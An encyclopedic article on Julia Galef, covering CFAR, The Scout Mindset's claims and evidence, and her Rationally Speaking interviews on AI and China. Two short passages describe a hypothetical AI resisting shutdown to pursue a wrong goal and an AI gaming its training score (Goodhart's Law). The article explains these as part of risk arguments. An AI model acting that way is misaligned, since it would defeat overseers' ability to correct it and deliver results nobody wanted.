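# Julia Galef, The Scout Mindset and her Rationally Speaking interviews on AI risk

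## Who is Julia Galef, and how did she come to the debate about AI?

Julia Galef (born 1983) is an American writer and speaker on reasoning and judgment. She hosted the podcast *Rationally Speaking* from 2010 to 2021. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on reasoning, and she was its president until 2016. Her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) is named after her term for the motivation to see things as they are, not as one wishes they were. Galef, who is not an AI researcher, came to the debate about AI through colleagues and podcast guests, many of whom regard advanced AI as a danger to human survival, and through a long-standing interest in how to judge such claims.

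Most of those colleagues belong to the rationalist community, a network that studies how to reason well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *The Scout Mindset*, the blogger Scott Alexander dates the community's beginnings to about 2007, when people interested in biases and decision-making gathered around the group blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. By his account, most of them moved on around 2012, some to AI "to try to save the world" and others to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose LessWrong essays gave the community much of its vocabulary, had also co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so people who came to read about bias encountered concerns about AI early. MIRI (2016) described its work as basic research on the safety of smarter-than-human AI.

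The basic argument for AI risk, meaning a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, has several steps, and critics dispute each one. Developers may build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including planning, persuasion and AI research itself. Such a system would not have good goals just because it was intelligent, and nobody has a reliable method for giving it goals that match human interests. A system with the wrong goal would have practical reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. If it were also more capable than the people trying to correct it, they might fail and might not get a second try.

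### From statistics to the skeptics

Julia Galef described her early career to Wiblin (2017) in *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*, recorded for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice based on effective altruism. At Columbia she switched from political science to economics and then to statistics, looking for more rigorous answers. She graduated in 2005, according to Scientific American's *Julia Galef*. She then held research jobs, including a year at the National Bureau of Economic Research and a year writing case studies at Harvard Business School, before starting a doctorate in economics, which she left after a year.

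She told Wiblin that she left because she was a generalist by temperament and distrusted how social scientists produced their results. One professor had told her, without embarrassment, that his team ran small surveys first to find the wording most likely to produce the answer they wanted in the published study. This was a few years before the replication crisis, when researchers found that a large share of published findings in fields such as psychology did not hold up when the studies were repeated.

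Galef then became a freelance journalist, writing at first about architecture and urban design. She liked the subject, but when she asked designers what evidence they had that a project worked, they were confused or put off. Scientists enjoyed being asked for evidence, so she moved to writing about science. In New York she also joined the organized skeptics, who campaign against pseudoscience. She began co-hosting the New York City Skeptics' podcast in February 2010, joined the group's board that August, and started a blog, *Measure of Doubt*, with her brother in 2011.

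Skeptics and rationalists overlap, but Galef told Wiblin that skeptics concentrate more on promoting the consensus view of a scientific field against misinformation and fraud, while rationalists and effective altruists ask which questions matter most. The difference is relevant to AI risk because in 2010 there was no settled expert view for a skeptic to defend, so anyone who took up the subject had to weigh the arguments directly.

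### The Straw Vulcan

Her best-known early work is a 2011 talk at the skeptics' conference Skepticon IV. The LessWrong post *Communicating rationality to the public* includes a full transcript by the user daenerys. In the talk, Galef used the term "Straw Vulcan", which she borrowed from TV Tropes, a website that catalogs storytelling devices. The term combines "straw man" with the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, aliens who suppress emotion in the name of logic. A Straw Vulcan, such as Mr. Spock, is a supposedly rational character whose logic fails so that someone else's passion or instinct can save the day.

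Galef began by separating two meanings of "rationality". Epistemic rationality means forming accurate beliefs by collecting evidence and adjusting one's confidence in proportion to it. Instrumental rationality means acting in the way most likely to achieve one's goals, whether selfish or altruistic. The two usually support each other, but a smoker who correctly judges the risk to her health, wants to live long and smokes anyway is epistemically rational without being instrumentally rational. Galef then tested five principles of Straw Vulcan reasoning against these definitions.

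The first is that a rational person expects others to be rational. In one episode Spock's shuttle crashes on a hostile planet, and he predicts that a show of superior weapons will make the inhabitants flee. They attack in anger, and he calls their reaction illogical. Galef replies that Spock has years of evidence about how others behave, and that ignoring it is a failure of epistemic rationality.

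The second principle, that no decision should be made until all the information is in, is mistaken because gathering information takes time or money, or involves risk. A good reasoner stops looking when more information isn't likely to be worth it. Galef compared this to buying lunch, where it makes sense to pay an extra dollar for a much better sandwich but not $300 for a slightly better one. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had mocked a "rational" suitor who calculates for so long that the woman he finally chooses has already married someone else. Galef used the same point against him, since a good reasoner would have taken the delay into account.

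For her third principle, on intuition, she used psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Intuition goes wrong on simple puzzles. If a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Yet a chess master trained on thousands of games can judge a board better at a glance than a novice can through careful analysis. Intuition deserves trust when time is short or experience is deep, and much less in situations without precedent. In one example, she said a hunch about whether AI research will end in global disaster probably comes from fiction, which has many more stories about robot apocalypses than about AI turning out to be pleasant and boring. She was warning about the source of the hunch and took no side on the danger itself.

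She spent longest on the fourth principle, that rational people have no emotions. She conceded part of it, since anxious people do overestimate risks. But Spock's view treats reason as a means to a goal and doesn't explain where the goal comes from. Someone who didn't care about any outcome more than another would have no reason to act, or even to prefer truth to ignorance. Emotion also seems to matter when people choose. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients whose brain injuries had cut off their emotional response to their own thoughts but left language and probabilistic reasoning intact. One spent about twenty minutes choosing between a pen and a wallet, then left a message asking to swap.

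Galef added that reason can also examine emotions. For example, a woman angry that her husband did not ask about her presentation assumes that he knew it mattered. If she never told him, her anger is epistemically irrational because it depends on a false belief. Spite that only damages one's own relationships is instrumentally irrational. Cognitive therapy is based on this idea. Patients write down the thought behind a feeling and look for evidence for it.

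The last principle is that only measurable things, such as money and efficiency, are worth valuing. Galef answered that such things are valuable only for what they bring. A friend once told her about trying to be "less rational", by which the friend meant enjoying sunsets.

Much of this is argument by definition. If rationality means whatever best serves truth and one's goals, nobody can have too much of it, and Galef conceded that her disagreement with one writer on crime policy was "sort of a semantic point". When to trust each kind of thinking is a harder question, and only evidence can answer it. A commenter on *Communicating rationality to the public* raised a different problem, which affects her diagram more than her advice. The commenter said she had made rationality a referee above both systems, when deliberate thinking itself involves consulting intuition and weighing the results.

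Writers on AI risk found the talk useful. Clearer Thinking (2015) pointed readers without 50 minutes to spare to a summary by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. The summary is a chapter of his book about AI, Facing the Intelligence Explosion. *Why Spock is Not Rational* explains that Muehlhauser included it because people who have not agreed on the "laws of thought" will argue about facts about AI, and only later discover that they disagree about how to establish facts. Galef's first contribution to the AI debate was thus background for the debate, published in Muehlhauser's book.

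Short videos brought the same material to a wider public. Big Think's *Julia Galef* lists one on the Straw Vulcan and another on the "commitment effect", the habit of staying too long with a plan, career or relationship. Others covered Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In a Big Think clip, she also warned that learning about biases can give people tools for rejecting other people's arguments. Her own remedy was a "surprise journal", a written record of the moments when events contradicted her expectations. It drew press attention in 2014, and she described it in *Slate* in January 2015. She thought people revise a belief more easily when they treat contrary evidence as a surprise.

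### CFAR and its link to AI safety

CFAR grew out of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. According to a passage quoted in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered to find a way around the problem. A week-long "minicamp" on rationality began that May, and a longer boot camp followed in the summer. In 2012 Galef moved from New York to Berkeley to help turn this work into a separate organization. Wallace (2021), in *58 minutes with … Julia Galef*, names the other founders as Salamon, the research scientist Andrew Critch and the educator Michael Smith. *The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong commentary, approved of the split on the grounds that work on rationality had brought the institute good recruits but was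 a distraction as a strategy against AI catastrophe.

The workshops lasted four and a half days and cost $3,900. Wallace mentions "goal factoring", which breaks a goal into smaller pieces, and "paired debugging", in which two people look for each other's blind spots. The technique that spread furthest is probably the "double crux". A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Galef gave Wiblin the hypothetical example of a meat-eater who thinks animals cannot suffer and would give up meat if persuaded otherwise. When two opponents find a claim that is a crux for both of them, they can argue about that claim and leave the rest. She admitted that they rarely find a single such claim.

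It is uncertain how well the training worked. CFAR ran a small randomized trial with 50 participants and found that those who attended had lower neuroticism and higher self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to get things done). But the trial relied on surveys of participants and people close to them, and neither outcome measures whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. Galef told Wiblin that research on improving judgment was perhaps a tenth the size of research demonstrating its flaws, and that most of it tested people in a contrived experiment on the same day.

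Galef left CFAR in 2016 to concentrate on writing, and Salamon succeeded her as president. That December, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* announced that the organization would direct its efforts at people working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. CFAR argued that poor collective thinking hindered AI safety more than a shortage of supporters did. Some readers objected. One had attended a workshop partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. Another feared that participants would face more pressure to accept that AI safety mattered, when they ought to think it through for themselves. This was a serious objection, because a school of reasoning loses much of its value if its staff decide in advance what students should conclude.

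CFAR was already connected to AI risk while Galef was president. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (December 2025), Salamon, writing for CFAR, said that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020, a period that includes Galef's whole presidency, came from AI-risk donors. She said they gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. Salamon also recalled that she had rated participants largely by whether they might do good AI safety work, donate or help spread the culture. She was describing herself and some of the staff, and did not attribute the habit to Galef.

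By its own count, CFAR ran about sixty retreats in those years and then went quiet. In September 2025, *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* announced its return with a part-time staff and a program that included "surprise logs". CFAR's *November 2025 workshop pilot program* reported the first mainline workshop since 2022. A second followed in early 2026, and in June, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene's *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* advertised another for that autumn. The new CFAR no longer plans its work around AI safety or recruits for it. It has also dropped its old case for donations and doesn't yet have a proven replacement. Salamon wrote that she would rather close CFAR than go back.

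A former employee, commenting on the relaunch, advised people to stay away. He alleged that certain staff had sometimes put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, though he thought more than 95 percent of participants had no problems. He said the absence of former colleagues, including Galef, gave him no reason to expect better. He declined to give details, so the allegation is hard to assess, but it is not directed at Galef.

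### Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

By 2017 Galef was working part-time for Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism that had also given CFAR millions of dollars. She worked as a contractor, without a grant, on a project she had proposed herself. She told Wiblin that the aim was to find important questions on which well-informed people disagree and to learn why. Her first examples were whether superintelligent AI was on the horizon and whether it would turn out well, followed by San Francisco's housing shortage and mass incarceration.

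Galef hosted dinners where experts with opposing views explained their reasoning to guests from technology, finance, government and the media. She called these dinners "un-debates". She had come to think that conversations went better when nobody was trying to convert anybody. At one dinner, on whether technology companies' hold on people's attention was a grave social problem, the guests found three or four cruxes of the disagreement. A factual one was whether apps were connected with depression. Galef doubted the data, and said that solid evidence would make her take the problem much more seriously. A philosophical one was whether to accept people's word if they knew the facts and still wanted to keep using an app. Galef was inclined to accept it, while her opponent thought the technology had already corrupted their judgment.

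Much less is on record about Galef's role at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. The biography on Penguin Random House's *Julia Galef* page describes her as "an advisor to OpenAI" and also mentions work with Open Philanthropy. It gives no dates for either role and does not explain what she advised OpenAI on. It cites her 2016 TED talk, so it was written that year or later. The biography establishes an affiliation with a leading AI developer, but it is not evidence that she had influence there or agreed with the company's views.

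### Rationally Speaking

The first episode of Rationally Speaking appeared on 1 February 2010, hosted by Galef and the philosopher of science Massimo Pigliucci and sponsored by the New York City Skeptics. Pigliucci left in 2015, and from that April Galef hosted alone, usually interviewing one guest every two weeks. The show also published transcripts. In 2017 she told Wiblin that a typical episode reached about 35,000 listeners and an occasional one about 100,000. The guest list on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, includes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the philosophers Peter Singer and Toby Ord.

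Galef said the show's purpose was to promote an approach to knowledge. She wanted to ask what counts as good evidence in a guest's field and how confident anyone could be about its questions, and she was happiest when guests stopped repeating prepared answers and had to think on the spot. According to the newsletter The Profile, she often asked guests what they had changed their minds about and what the strongest arguments against their view were. An interviewer who works this way will often voice positions she does not hold, so Galef's questions are poor evidence of her opinions.

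In the last episode of Rationally Speaking, number 263, released on 23 December 2021, Galef interviewed the economist Michael Faye about whether cash is the best way to help the poor. ChatGPT came out eleven months later, so all of the show's discussions of AI aired before most of its listeners had used a chatbot like it.

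## What does The Scout Mindset claim, and how good is its evidence?

Galef started CFAR believing that people would reason better if they knew things like the ten most common biases or a five-step procedure for making decisions. She told Dylan Matthews (2021) of Vox that she came to doubt this because people mostly used such knowledge against others, as she had warned in her Big Think clip. They lacked the desire to find their own mistakes. Her book, published in April 2021, is therefore mainly about motivation. It contrasts scout mindset with soldier mindset, in which people defend what they already believe or want to believe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

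Galef took the military metaphor from ordinary English, in which people shore up a position, shoot down an argument or concede a point. A scout may hope to find a bridge across the river, but she doesn't draw one on the map unless it is there. Galef told the podcaster Auren Hoffman that nobody is purely a scout or a soldier, and people move along a spectrum depending on the day and the topic. The terms apply only to how people decide what to believe, so an entrepreneur in scout mindset can still settle on a plan, follow it for three months and reconsider it if sales are disappointing.

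### The Dreyfus affair

Galef's main example is the Dreyfus affair, the focus of her 2016 TEDx talk *Why you think you're right*, which has about eight million views. In 1894 French officers pieced together a torn memo from a wastepaper basket and learned that someone in their ranks was selling secrets to Germany. They soon suspected Alfred Dreyfus, the only Jewish officer of his rank in a strongly anti-Semitic army. He had a clean record and no apparent motive. The officers decided that his handwriting matched the memo, although outside experts were much less sure. When they searched his apartment and found nothing, they concluded that he had hidden the evidence. They also counted his good memory against him, reasoning that a spy has a lot to remember. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment on Devil's Island.

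Colonel Georges Picquart, who later took charge of the investigating department, shared his colleagues' anti-Semitism and at first assumed that Dreyfus was guilty. Then he discovered that the spying had continued after Dreyfus went to prison, and that another officer's handwriting matched the memo far better. His superiors replied that a second spy must have learned to imitate Dreyfus's handwriting. Picquart kept investigating and spent time in prison for it. Galef credits him with winning Dreyfus's exoneration, which took ten years. She admires him more because he was anti-Semitic and so had the same reasons as everyone else to leave the case alone.

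In the talk, Galef said historians think the officers sincerely believed in their case. That describes the first investigation better than what followed. In 1896 Major Hubert-Joseph Henry, who worked in the same department, forged a letter to incriminate Dreyfus. So at least one of Picquart's opponents was lying, a problem that better reasoning does not fix.

The reasoning about the apartment search was clearly wrong. If finding secret papers would have made Dreyfus look guiltier, finding none had to make him look less guilty. Suppose an investigator thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, and expects a search to turn up papers 40 percent of the time if the suspect is guilty and 5 percent of the time if he is innocent. The probability of an empty search is then 60 percent if he is guilty and 95 percent if he is innocent. By Bayes' rule, an empty search lowers the probability of guilt from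 50 percent to 60/(60 + 95), or about 39 percent. The 60 percent already includes the chance that a clever spy hid everything.

Galef gave a second example to the physicist Sean Carroll in *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*. During the Second World War, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, saw no sign of subterfuge by Japanese Americans and took this as confirmation that they were planning it.

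### Why people choose the soldier

*Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"* (Bensinger, 2021) describes soldier mindset as having both emotional and social benefits. Soldier mindset comforts a student who can blame the grader for a bad mark, and it keeps up the morale of a founder who is certain of success. A salesman who believes his own pitch can be more persuasive. Soldier mindset also helps people belong, since groups tend to be kinder to members who share their beliefs.

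Galef accepts that these benefits are real but thinks people overrate them, since the comfort is immediate and the harm comes later. The harm is also harder to trace, because each small self-deception strengthens the habit and may need another to protect it. She adds an evolutionary reason in a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*. Human instincts developed when people had to adapt to the life, skills and social group they were born into. People now have more freedom to change their circumstances, so an accurate view of them is more useful. This explanation is plausible, though hard to test.

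Galef argues only that people would benefit from being somewhat more truth-seeking than they are by default. She told Carroll that she had never heard an adequate defense of the stronger claim that everyone is always better off being rational.

Even this depends on whether people can get the same benefits honestly. Galef says the social psychologist Carol Tavris and her co-author argue in *Mistakes Were Made (But Not by Me)* that people who stopped justifying their past choices would be consumed by regret. Galef asked why people could not admit a mistake and still be happy. She told Carroll that she had found a third option like this in basically every case people had put to her.

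One of Galef's methods is to ask how bad it would be if an unwelcome claim were true before asking whether it is true. She once spent a week inventing reasons not to apologize to a friend. Then she imagined she had to apologize, drafted the words in her head and realized the friend would probably be grateful. After that she could see that she owed the apology. When she reads criticism of a group she belongs to, she imagines the critic is right and plans how she would say so in public. Her most extreme example is Steven Callahan, a sailor who spent 76 days on a raft in the Atlantic and found some comfort in planning for the worst.

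Galef uses company founders as examples when she discusses morale and persuasion. Jeff Bezos gave Amazon about a 30 percent chance of success and told early investors that they would probably lose their money. Elon Musk gave SpaceX less than a 10 percent chance. Such a bet can still be sensible if the potential gain is large and the founder can bear the loss. Galef also distinguishes certainty about the facts from a self-assured manner, and thinks the manner is mostly what persuades people.

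Scott Alexander, who liked the book, found some of this a little facile, since much of it amounts to advice to have true beliefs and feel good anyway. He also pointed out that if clear thinking requires emotional maturity, it will be just as hard to teach. Galef's examples show that self-deception is often unnecessary, but they can't show that a painless alternative always exists.

### Thought experiments for spotting bias

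Soldier mindset is mostly unconscious, so people rarely detect it by asking themselves "Am I being fair?" Galef proposes thought experiments in which they change a detail that shouldn't matter and check whether their judgment changes. A voter who wants to excuse a politician can imagine a politician from the other party in the same scandal. Someone who likes a study's conclusion can ask whether she would trust the same methods if they had produced the opposite result. An American who defends miles and Fahrenheit can imagine living in a metric country and hearing a proposal to switch to them.

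Another test is to imagine a choice without social pressure, such as whether she would still want to marry or have children if only 5 percent of people did. Barack Obama used a version of this test on his advisers. When one agreed with him, he would pretend to have changed his mind and ask the adviser to defend the original view. A further test is to imagine how an outsider would see the situation. When Japanese competitors were beating Intel in memory chips, its leaders asked what a newly hired chief executive would do, and moved the company into microprocessors.

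A changed answer does not prove bias. Alexander noted that someone may keep a first name he would never have chosen because changing it is a nuisance. He also raised a harder problem with the test for studies. Under Bayes' rule, an implausible claim needs stronger evidence than a plausible one, so a reader can reasonably examine a study in favor of telepathy more harshly than one against it. The thought experiments are a good way to find beliefs that need a second look, but the person still has to work out why her answer changed.

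Scout mindset also doesn't require people to investigate everything. Carroll raised the EmDrive, a supposed engine that would move a spacecraft without expelling anything, which would violate conservation of momentum. Galef said it was honest to call an idea too improbable to be worth one's time, and more honest than making up a weak rebuttal. But she said she would suspect her own motives if she became angry when other people looked into it.

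### Putting a number on a belief

Galef encourages people to express beliefs as probabilities, partly because moving from 90 to 70 percent feels less like surrender than giving up a belief entirely. To find the probability, she suggests comparing the belief with a bet of known odds. For example, a woman who feels "pretty sure" that her builder will finish by June can imagine choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. One pays if he finishes by June, and the other pays if she draws a red ball from a box of 100 balls, 80 of which are red. If she prefers the box, she is less than 80 percent confident. She then changes the number of red balls until she has no preference between the bets. If that happens at 70 red balls, she is about 70 percent confident.

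This tells her how confident she is, but not whether she should be. To find out, she needs to check her calibration by recording her claims and counting how many prove true. Suppose she makes ten claims at 80 percent confidence and six prove true. If she were well calibrated, she would expect eight, so she appears overconfident by 20 percentage points. But ten claims are too few to be sure. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, six or fewer would still prove true about 12 percent of the time. If she made 100 such claims and only 60 proved true, bad luck would be a very poor explanation, because the chance of a result that bad is below one in 100,000.

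Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. Her six correct claims each add 0.04 and her four wrong ones each add 0.64, for an average of 0.28. Her extra confidence gave her a worse score than she would have got by saying 50 percent every time (0.25) or 60 percent every time (0.24). Calibration also has limits as a goal, since someone who knows nothing can be perfectly calibrated by answering every yes-or-no question with "50 percent."

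### Holding an identity lightly

The last part of the book is about beliefs that have become part of a person's identity, so that disagreement feels like an attack. The investor Paul Graham advises people to let as few things as possible into their identity. Galef tried this and ended up insisting that she was not an effective altruist, only someone who worked with effective altruists and agreed with them. This was awkward, and she also thought that public support could help a good cause. She now recommends accepting the label while mentally separating the group's beliefs from one's own. She supports the group only as long as she thinks it is right and doing good.

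This can affect what people do for a cause. The Humane League, an animal welfare group, used to demonstrate outside the homes of scientists who experimented on animals. Under a new director, David Coman-Hidy, it turned to farm animals, which are far more numerous, and negotiated with agricultural companies for better treatment. It won several concessions, although other activists resented it for working with people they saw as the enemy.

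Galef also suggests making scout mindset itself a source of pride, and Matthews asked whether that would create another tribe. She answered that it depends on what people take pride in, since pride in always being right discourages them from noticing mistakes, while pride in admitting mistakes encourages it. Matthews was not fully persuaded, because effective altruists also take pride in careful reasoning and he had still felt an urge to protect Scott Alexander from critical press coverage because Alexander was "one of us". Galef replied with her "How bad would it be?" exercise. That may help one person calm down, but it is less clear that it would stop a group of self-described scouts from going easy on one another.

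### Illustrations and tests

Galef's evidence includes a check of Mr. Spock's predictions, which extends the complaint about him in her Straw Vulcan talk. According to Jackson, in *Expert says Spock is a 'caricature' of rationality*, she searched all the *Star Trek* transcripts she could find for words such as "odds", "probably" and "definitely", and recorded whether each of his predictions came true. Events he called impossible happened 83 percent of the time. In general, the more confident he was, the less likely he was to be right. Jackson does not give the number of predictions, so the 83 percent could be as few as five cases out of six.

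A joking LessWrong post, *In Defence of Spock*, argues that television leaves out all the dull occasions when Spock was right, so his on-screen predictions are a biased sample. The same objection applies to Galef's tally of them. A commenter replied that the dramatic predictions are also the most important, and that someone who correctly predicts 365 sunrises but gets one asteroid impact wrong is still a bad forecaster. Either way, writers decided the outcomes, so the tally illustrates poor calibration well but is not evidence of how real people reason.

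Bezos and Musk show that certainty isn't necessary for success, but they don't show that realistic founders do better, because Galef chose people who had already succeeded. A fairer study would start with forecasts that founders made before anyone knew the results. Clearer Thinking tried something similar for Musk, gathering as many of his predictions as it could find, whether right or wrong. Alexander added Sam Bankman-Fried to Galef's list of founders. Bankman-Fried had put his own chance of success at 20 to 25 percent, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud.

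The evidence that soldier mindset exists is better. In *Why you think you're right*, Galef cites experiments on capital punishment in which people found flaws in a study when it contradicted their view and accepted it when it agreed with them. These experiments do test motivated reasoning, because the researchers could vary the study's conclusion, but they don't test her remedies.

She also uses a graph by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School, which she calls the "graph of despair". Kahan measured people's scientific knowledge and reasoning, and compared liberals' and conservatives' views on whether human activity is warming the planet. Galef, recalling the figures for Carroll, said that about 30 to 40 percent of both groups agreed at the low end of the scale, while in the top 1 percent close to 100 percent of liberals and about 20 percent of conservatives did. A popular interpretation is that clever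 people are better at deceiving themselves. Galef thinks it more likely that they care more about politics and know what their side expects them to believe. Carroll found both explanations plausible, and this kind of graph can't show which is right. It does support her weaker claim that knowledge doesn't protect against motivated reasoning.

The book goes further in its central claim, which is that a change of attitude would improve judgment. In her TED talk, Galef said researchers had found that curiosity, openness and a secure sense of self-worth predict good judgment and have little to do with IQ, but she did not name the studies. The closest established concept is the psychologist Jonathan Baron's "actively open-minded thinking", which Lovett (2022), in *Objectivity or Advocacy?*, calls a more theoretically sophisticated version of scout mindset. Actively open-minded thinking requires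 a thorough search for evidence, no bias toward one conclusion, and confidence that matches what the search turns up. But Baron's questionnaire asks people how they think one *should* reason, and Galef told Carroll that it does not really measure how they actually reason.

Forecasting tournaments come closer to measuring actual judgment. Galef interviewed the psychologist Phil Tetlock, whose volunteers had won tournaments sponsored by the US government, in Rationally Speaking's *Phil Tetlock on "Superforecasting"* (2015). According to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, the volunteers beat every rival, including thousands of intelligence staff with access to classified information. The podcast The Studies Show lists research in which people who updated more often made better forecasts, which fits Galef's advice. It also lists later work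 disputing that teamwork makes superforecasters more accurate.

Galef and Tetlock also discussed how far skill in one field, such as politics or economics, carries over to others. The tournaments covered many countries and subjects, so success did not depend only on expertise in one area. But every question needed a clear answer soon enough to be scored, so forecasters got regular feedback, which people rarely get when they choose a career or estimate the risk of human extinction. The tournaments also rewarded ability, practice and effort, and none isolated the effect of wanting the truth. No test described here increases scout mindset in half of a group and finds that their judgment improves.

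Some admirers have gone well beyond this evidence. The British political strategist Dominic Cummings tweeted that tens of thousands of people who died of COVID-19 might still be alive if the 20 most influential people in the government's response had absorbed the book. Michael Shermer was more measured in his *Wall Street Journal* review, where he called it engaging and enlightening.

### Do causes need soldiers?

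Galef argues that even a lawyer or an activist should think like a scout, because an advocate who knows the weak points of a case can prepare for them. Lovett, a psychologist who reviews disability evaluations, finds this unpersuasive as a general rule. He describes a single mother who has failed the exam to become a teacher's aide and needs a diagnosis of a learning disability to get special arrangements for a second attempt. If her test scores are average, a slanted report might get her the job, whereas an accurate one would hurt her chances.

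The example is strongest against the idea that honest *reports* always serve a client. Galef's claim is about what advocates believe, and a psychologist could know that the scores are average and still write a misleading report. But deliberate lying is difficult and risky, and a psychologist who has talked himself into the diagnosis may write a more convincing report with a clear conscience. In that case soldier mindset helps the client, but it harms other candidates and weakens trust in psychologists.

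Lovett also questions how much individuals can do on their own, since psychologists who withhold a diagnosis may lose referrals or go unpaid. He recommends discussing these pressures with students before they face them, and favors stricter definitions of disability and public funding for evaluations in the long run. When people lose money by giving the right answer, changing how they are paid may do more than trying to change their attitudes.

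Galef partly concedes the point about activists. She told Carroll that soldiers had clearly changed the world, and that she suspected scouts were more effective but could not prove it. She could only point to successful scouts, such as the leaders of the Humane League.

A deeper objection follows from the theory of the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who argue that reason evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. In their view, people are therefore one-sided when they defend their own views but more demanding when they assess someone else's, and a group that disagrees can reach a better answer than its members would alone. If this is right, one-sidedness is part of a useful division of labor, and it may be better to organize good debates than to reform each participant.

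Quillette's *The Scout Mindset* (2021) compares Galef's habits of mind to "critical rationalism", the philosopher Karl Popper's name for his approach. But Popper's view partly matches Sperber's, since he thought scientific objectivity came from scientists criticizing one another and did not depend on each of them being impartial.

Carroll told Galef that some excellent physicists take a similar view. They say scientists should be the strongest advocates of their own ideas and let competition among ideas sort out the results. Galef replied that this might work if everyone else behaved like an ideal jury, but that in practice few people examine the arguments closely, and ideas get published and presented in TED talks without much checking. She thought the problem was worse in social science, where experiments are seldom decisive. If she is right, Sperber's division of labor can still work,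 but only when enough listeners are willing to change their minds.

She also told Clearer Thinking that it was too much to ask everyone she disagreed with to be in scout mindset, and that she was looking for ways to learn from people who were not. Two people in scout mindset may still disagree. Carroll said he completely disagrees about consciousness with the philosopher David Chalmers, whom he considers open-minded and highly rational. Galef said she would have found such a lasting disagreement less plausible ten years earlier, but she had come to think that people with different prior beliefs can look at the same evidence and honestly disagree about which conclusion it supports.

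## How did Rationally Speaking examine AI and existential risk?

Rationally Speaking spent little time on AI. Winamp's *Rationally Speaking Podcast* and My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking Podcast* describe the last 129 of its 263 episodes, which ran from May 2015 to December 2021 and cover nearly all of Galef's time as sole host. Five of the descriptions mention AI. Three more episodes were about humanity's long-term future or global catastrophes in general, and two were about laboratory research on dangerous viruses. AI may also have come up in passing in other episodes.

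In October 2018 Galef interviewed Peter Eckersley, who had worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups. They first discussed privacy, including whether governments or industry pose the greater threat and whether protecting privacy can conflict with keeping markets competitive. They then discussed Eckersley's work measuring progress in AI and debated how far recent progress justified optimism.

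In April 2019, Galef and the journalist Kelsey Piper, who covered long-term issues for Vox's *Future Perfect*, discussed why people disagree about AI risk and the pros and cons of "steelmanning", which means answering the strongest version of an opponent's argument. Galef had discussed Robert Aumann's theorem on disagreement with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2015. The theorem applies to two people who start with the same prior beliefs and update by Bayes' rule. If each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. People who keep disagreeing about AI must therefore fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Differing priors are an obvious candidate, because there is no past case of smarter-than-human AI to bring them closer.

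In September 2019 the decision theorist David Manheim explained Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. A hospital under pressure to shorten its waiting list may make the list harder to join. Similarly, an AI system trained to raise a score may do so in ways its developers never wanted. This supports one step in the argument for AI risk, the claim that nobody can reliably give an AI the right goals. It doesn't show that the result would be a catastrophe, since most bad targets lead only to waste and cheating.

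### Helen Toner on China

Two weeks after interviewing Piper, Galef interviewed Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had recently returned from China. Rationally Speaking's *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence* (2019) lists among their topics why the idea of an "AI arms race" is flawed and why measures of China's abilities are overstated. The topics are connected because people who believe in a race usually cite some measure on which China is ahead or catching up.

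Galef asked about one of these measures, the claim that China publishes more papers on deep learning than the United States. Toner thought the number meant something but was frustrated that people quoted it without caveats, a complaint she called "a very Rationally Speaking thing to say". Some counts seemed to identify Chinese papers by surname. Galef noted that many people with Chinese surnames work at American AI companies, and Toner added that many of them are American citizens. It is also unclear which country should get credit for a paper by a Chinese citizen at an American university. Simple counts ignore quality, which citations measure better, though imperfectly. Academics in the two countries also have different incentives. Toner's partner, a chemistry student spending a month in Shanghai, had told her that his professor's salary there depended on how many papers the laboratory produced.

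The complaint about surnames does not apply to Stanford's 2018 AI Index, which assigned papers to countries by the authors' main organization and counted a paper by authors at Harvard and Oxford once for the US and once for the UK. Toner's points about quality and incentives still apply to that count.

Toner also criticized an argument she often heard in Washington, that China has a built-in advantage in machine learning because the technology needs a lot of data and China has more people and weaker privacy controls. Galef had heard the same idea expressed by comparing data to oil. Toner said each step was partly true, but that the argument treats consumer data as if it were all data. The United States has far more military data, such as satellite imagery, and Toner had read that it also had better data for self-driving cars. Much of the internet is in English. Oil can be sold to almost anyone,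 but shopping records are of little use for training a car to drive. Toner also doubted that Chinese companies could easily combine data from different sources.

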